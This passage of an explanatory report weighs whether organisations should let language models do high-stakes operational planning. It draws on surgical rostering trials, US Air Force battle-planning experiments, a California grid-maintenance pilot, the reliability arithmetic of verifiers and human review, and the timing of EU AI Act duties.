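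Thresholds for higher reliability may change at a different pace. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. METR has found similar long-term trends for the two horizons, so this comparison may not be typical. It still shows that a large improvement at 50 percent is weak evidence of improvement at the success rate a user needs.

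A test can also become too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks don't extend far enough. A scheduling test needs a generator that can produce harder instances as models improve, or its results will eventually give only a minimum value for the failure threshold.

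Old results are sometimes impossible to reproduce. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Verma notes that model providers give users no way to confirm that they are running the same version as before. A model could therefore change under the same name and become worse at a particular task.

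A company that relies on a threshold can check it by running new instances from the same generator after every announced update and at regular intervals in between. Suppose it tests 200 instances at the difficulty where the model used to succeed 99 percent of the time, and investigates if the model fails six or more. This test would detect a fall to 95 percent about 94 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of checks. It would usually miss a fall to 98 percent, even though that would double the number of invalid plans.

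## What the results imply for delegating high-stakes operational planning

A hospital deciding whether to let a language model write its rosters needs to know the model's measured failure rate, how often its own staff get rosters wrong, and whether anyone would notice a bad roster in time.

### The case against delegation

The case against delegation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Operational planning contains NP-hard problems.
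2. Language models fail on such problems beyond some level of difficulty.
3. Nobody can reliably foresee the failures.
4. Failures that go unnoticed are costly.
5. Organisations should therefore not delegate operational planning to language models.

The first premise is true, but it applies to every planner. When a flight is delayed, an airline has to rearrange aircraft, crews and passengers together. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, 2026) describes software that does this partly with heuristics, which usually find good plans but don't guarantee the best one. Swiss International Airlines uses the software every day, and it has saved 12 million euros. An airline that refused any planner without a guarantee would have to give up this software too.

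Human planners don't guarantee valid schedules either. *A Goal Programming Model for Nurse Shift Scheduling Incorporating Flexible Constraints* describes a 28-day roster for 44 operating-room nurses that the solver CP-SAT proved optimal. The new roster eliminated all the rest-period violations the researchers had identified for subcontracted nurses, which suggests that earlier rosters contained some.

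The second premise holds for the models tested so far, but the level of difficulty keeps rising. Gemini 3.1 Pro already matches competition-winning planners on some classical tasks. The premise is also too narrow, because models fail to follow some long lists of rules that require no search.

A model that plans one kind of project well may do worse on another. OpenAI's o3 came first on Jain and Wetter's mixed projects but only fourth on their data centre projects, although both sets combine the same kinds of rules. A company that had chosen o3 for its mixed-set results would have picked the wrong model for moving servers. Testing on the company's own kind of project would have avoided this mistake. It would also have shown in advance how often the model fails, though not which plans will fail.

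The fourth premise is also true, but it applies only to unnoticed failures. If a program can detect a bad plan before anyone acts on it, the only consequence may be a second attempt. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that some other way of planning would do better. Without it, the premises support only the narrower conclusion that nobody should carry out a high-stakes plan that only the model has checked.

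### Thirty daily plans

Suppose a model writes one plan a day, and each plan is right with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all the plans in a 30-day month are right is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

About one month in four would therefore contain at least one bad plan, and the chance of a whole year without one is below 3 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of a month without a bad plan, the model would have to get about 99.97 percent of its plans right.

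A verifier changes what happens to the bad plans. In an invented example, four out of five bad plans break a rule that the verifier checks, and the rest break a rule that is missing from it:

| Over 30 days | No verifier | Verifier with missing rules | Verifier with every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no bad plan goes into use | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Chance of at least one rejected plan | 0% | 21% | 26% |

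Even with the complete verifier, the organisation will have no plan on some days. A hospital preparing next month's roster can try again, but an airline dispatcher with a flight leaving in 20 minutes may not have time. An incomplete verifier also approves plans that break an unstated or mistranslated rule. Neither verifier would reject a valid job-shop schedule that takes four times as long as necessary, unless the rules limit its length.

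The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a model misreads a rule that matters in only one month out of a hundred, it could produce 30 bad plans in that month and none in the other 99. Its average success rate would still be 99 percent, but the organisation would get a bad plan every day for a month instead of one occasionally.

### On-call rosters for surgeons

In *Automating Rule-Compliant and Equitable Call Schedules for Orthopedic Surgery Residents*, Vivekanantha, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a verifier in a simulated hospital trial. They modelled ten 28-day rosters of invented residents on those of a Canadian surgical training programme. After meeting with chief residents, they set 14 rules. For example, no resident could be on call on consecutive days, and anyone on call on a Friday also had to cover the Sunday. In five of the ten rosters,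 some junior residents needed a senior as backup.

GPT-5.2 wrote each roster directly, and a Python program checked it. If the roster broke a rule, the model started again, and the run ended after three rejections in a row. Over three runs of each of the ten cases, all 15 runs without backup succeeded, as did 13 of the 15 with backup. A successful run took five and a half minutes on average and cost 19 cents.

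The 93 percent overall success rate is for the model and verifier together. In the cases with backup, GPT-5.2 completed 25 rosters, and the verifier rejected 12 of them for breaking a rule. Without the verifier, those 12 would have been accepted. At that rejection rate, about 11 percent of runs, or one to two out of 15, would have three rejections in a row by chance, so the two failures are unsurprising. Both failures also involved the same inputs as runs that succeeded.

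The prompt may have caused some of the rejections. Its instructions were to assign residents in a fixed order, juniors first, with "no global backtracking", which ruled out the kind of search a tightly constrained roster can require.

Fourteen attempts also exceeded the 500-second limit. One run timed out seven times and took at least 58 minutes without producing a valid roster.

Vivekanantha and colleagues argue that a language model adapts to local rules more easily than conventional software, because users can write the rules in English. But their verifier needs the same rules in code, so someone still has to formalise them. They also contrast their run times with those of earlier solver-based systems that took hours, but they did not run a solver on their own rosters. One of the earlier systems solved a much larger problem, scheduling 56 residents across four hospitals.

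A roster can follow all 14 rules and still be bad. The rules would allow a resident to be on call on Friday, Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday, four nights in seven days. A chief resident might reject that roster at once, but the program would accept it. The trial did not measure whether the system reduced the chief residents' workload or whether residents liked the rosters.

### Air Force battle plans

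The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second experiment, software teams had two weeks to build tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Some of the machine plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to account for the right sensor for the weather.

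The Air Force Test Center's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as about as accurate as people. For one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so one fault caused more than two-thirds of its invalid recommendations. A missing or mistranslated rule would likewise make many plans invalid at once.

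In the third experiment, in September 2025, several AI tools and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

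The comparison favoured the tool in several ways. The 97 percent figure is for the best tool alone, while the human figure covers the operators as a group. Most operators had trained for air operations but had to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace under deliberate time pressure. They also had to read about 20 pages of new material, which they often forgot or misremembered. The winning company, by contrast, had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance before its software used them.

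The test's simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand, Henley explains in the Air Force account *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The result therefore doesn't show that the tools had overcome the kind of weather error seen in the previous experiment.

Neither account identifies the best tool as a language model, though Henley mentions language models when discussing the risk of false outputs. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and people still made the final decision. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process.

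Later rounds have remained experiments. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still analysing data from a larger test held in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes plans to move successful tools to classified networks. Some military AI is already used in combat. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits a machine-learning tool with saving aircraft, but such a tool need not be a language model or write plans.

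### Maintenance requests on a power grid

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's power grid, has piloted a language model for handling planned maintenance. Power companies ask to take lines or generators out of service, and operators must check each request because an error can disrupt the grid. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a tool intended to flag unusual requests, identify the affected parts of the grid and recommend next steps from established procedures. The tool only advises operators, who keep the final authority.

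In CAISO's outage management pilot, the developers created artificial test cases, and grid operators then tested the tool's four components one at a time. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* quotes "AI systems can hallucinate" as the reason. CAISO does not appear to have published results, so the pilot shows how one cautious organisation divided the work but not how well the model did it.

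No organisation in these cases routinely carries out plans made by a language model. Hospitals and airlines do use other planning software. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* reports that a rule-based system reduced scheduling time in practice, but that most research on AI and surgical scheduling has not gone beyond testing algorithms.

### Which parts of planning to delegate

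Planning consists of several kinds of work, and the evidence differs for each. The two-rack move contains all of them:

| Part | Example from the two-rack move |
|---|---|
| Eliciting constraints | Finding out when the convoy is out of service |
| Formalising | Setting the convoy's capacity to zero in those minutes |
| Searching | Discovering that rack 2 has to travel first |
| Checking | Comparing the timetable with every rule |
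| Replanning | Finding a new timetable when the convoy returns late |
| Authorising | Deciding to move the racks on this timetable |

A language model can interview staff and draft a list of constraints, and mistakes at this stage do little harm if someone corrects the list. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity*, a study of hospital rosters, describes language models as already useful for learning people's preferences, but calls their reliability for real scheduling decisions an open question. There is no comparable support for letting a model decide that the list is complete. In the surgical trial, the researchers and chief residents supplied the constraints.

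Models can translate rules into code, but their accuracy varies widely with the task and the preparation. The Air Force's best result came after people had done much of this work. A model's translation is therefore a draft until someone has tested it.

If a formal model exists and a solver can handle the problem, there is little reason to have a language model search for a plan instead. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch, whose evolved programs failed on large, tightly constrained projects, still see promise in the approach when valid plans are plentiful but good ones are hard to find. Having a language model write the plan directly is also reasonable for small problems, or when nobody has time to build a formal model, as long as an independent check follows.

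A conventional program should check every rule that can be stated formally. People need to judge whether a battle plan is tactically sound or a roster is humane, because no complete list of rules exists for either. A second language model may help by pointing out possible problems, but its approval does not guarantee that the plan is sound.

Speed matters most in replanning, which is also where there is the least evidence on language models. The hospital study suggests that they are useful for rapid replanning, but *R-ConstraintBench* and *SCHEDBench* only test building schedules from scratch. After a disruption, a planner can't change what has already happened and usually wants to change as little as possible of the rest. Airlines already have specialised software for this.

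Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch also trained a specialised neural network that produced large project schedules in under a second. On the measure being minimised, its schedules were on average 38 percent above the best known, compared with less than 1 percent for the best CP-SAT setup, which took about 28 seconds. They suggest using such a network when a planner must generate schedules for many scenarios quickly. The network isn't a language model, but its results show how much quality a planner may have to give up for speed.

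**Authorising.** Some disruptions leave no valid plan. If the convoy returns at minute 112 instead of 88, it cannot finish rack 2's 58-minute trip before going out of service again at minute 169. Rack 2 then has to wait until the convoy is back in service, and it misses its deadline by two minutes, just as it does when rack 1 travels first. A solver can establish that no valid plan exists, and a language model could suggest moving the deadline or hiring another truck, but someone responsible for the servers has to decide whether two minutes matter. The grid operator and the Air Force both left such decisions to people, so their trials provide no evidence for handing them to a model.

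### What human reviewers can catch

Organisations often rely on human reviewers for whatever a verifier can't check. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the second Air Force experiment, expected that people would need to confirm that machine plans were viable. But the subtle errors in those plans are harder to notice than absurd ones, and correcting them takes more expertise.

Reviewers may also have too many solutions to read. According to the Air Force Test Center, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour. At one minute per solution, a reviewer would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. A program would have to choose the few solutions that a person sees, and its choices would also need testing.

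When a model is reliable, a reviewer's good record does not show that the reviewer is paying attention. If 99 percent of daily plans are right, a reviewer sees a bad one only three or four times a year, and someone who approves every plan without reading it would also be right 99 percent of the time. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output *automation bias*.

The third Air Force experiment provides some indirect evidence about trust. One operator, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic but told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust in the system as a starting point. Such trust is reasonable if operators find and fix the remaining problems. The published accounts don't report how many bad plans operators accepted, so they can't show whether operators came to trust the tools too much. The surgical trial doesn't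 show this either, because one of the researchers verified the rosters in place of the chief residents who would normally review them.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by occasionally giving them a plan with a known error. If they catch 59 such errors without missing one, their miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5 percent. The planted errors should include violations of rules that the verifier doesn't cover, since catching those depends on human review.

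### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Neither article sets a minimum success rate, so a provider can't comply just by reaching a particular one.

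These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and critical infrastructure, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices or machinery, and describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

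Even then, much operational planning may fall outside these duties. In employment, the Act covers systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or characteristics, so one that builds rosters from availability alone might not count. For electricity supply, it covers safety components, so a tool that only helps operators review maintenance requests may not qualify. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.
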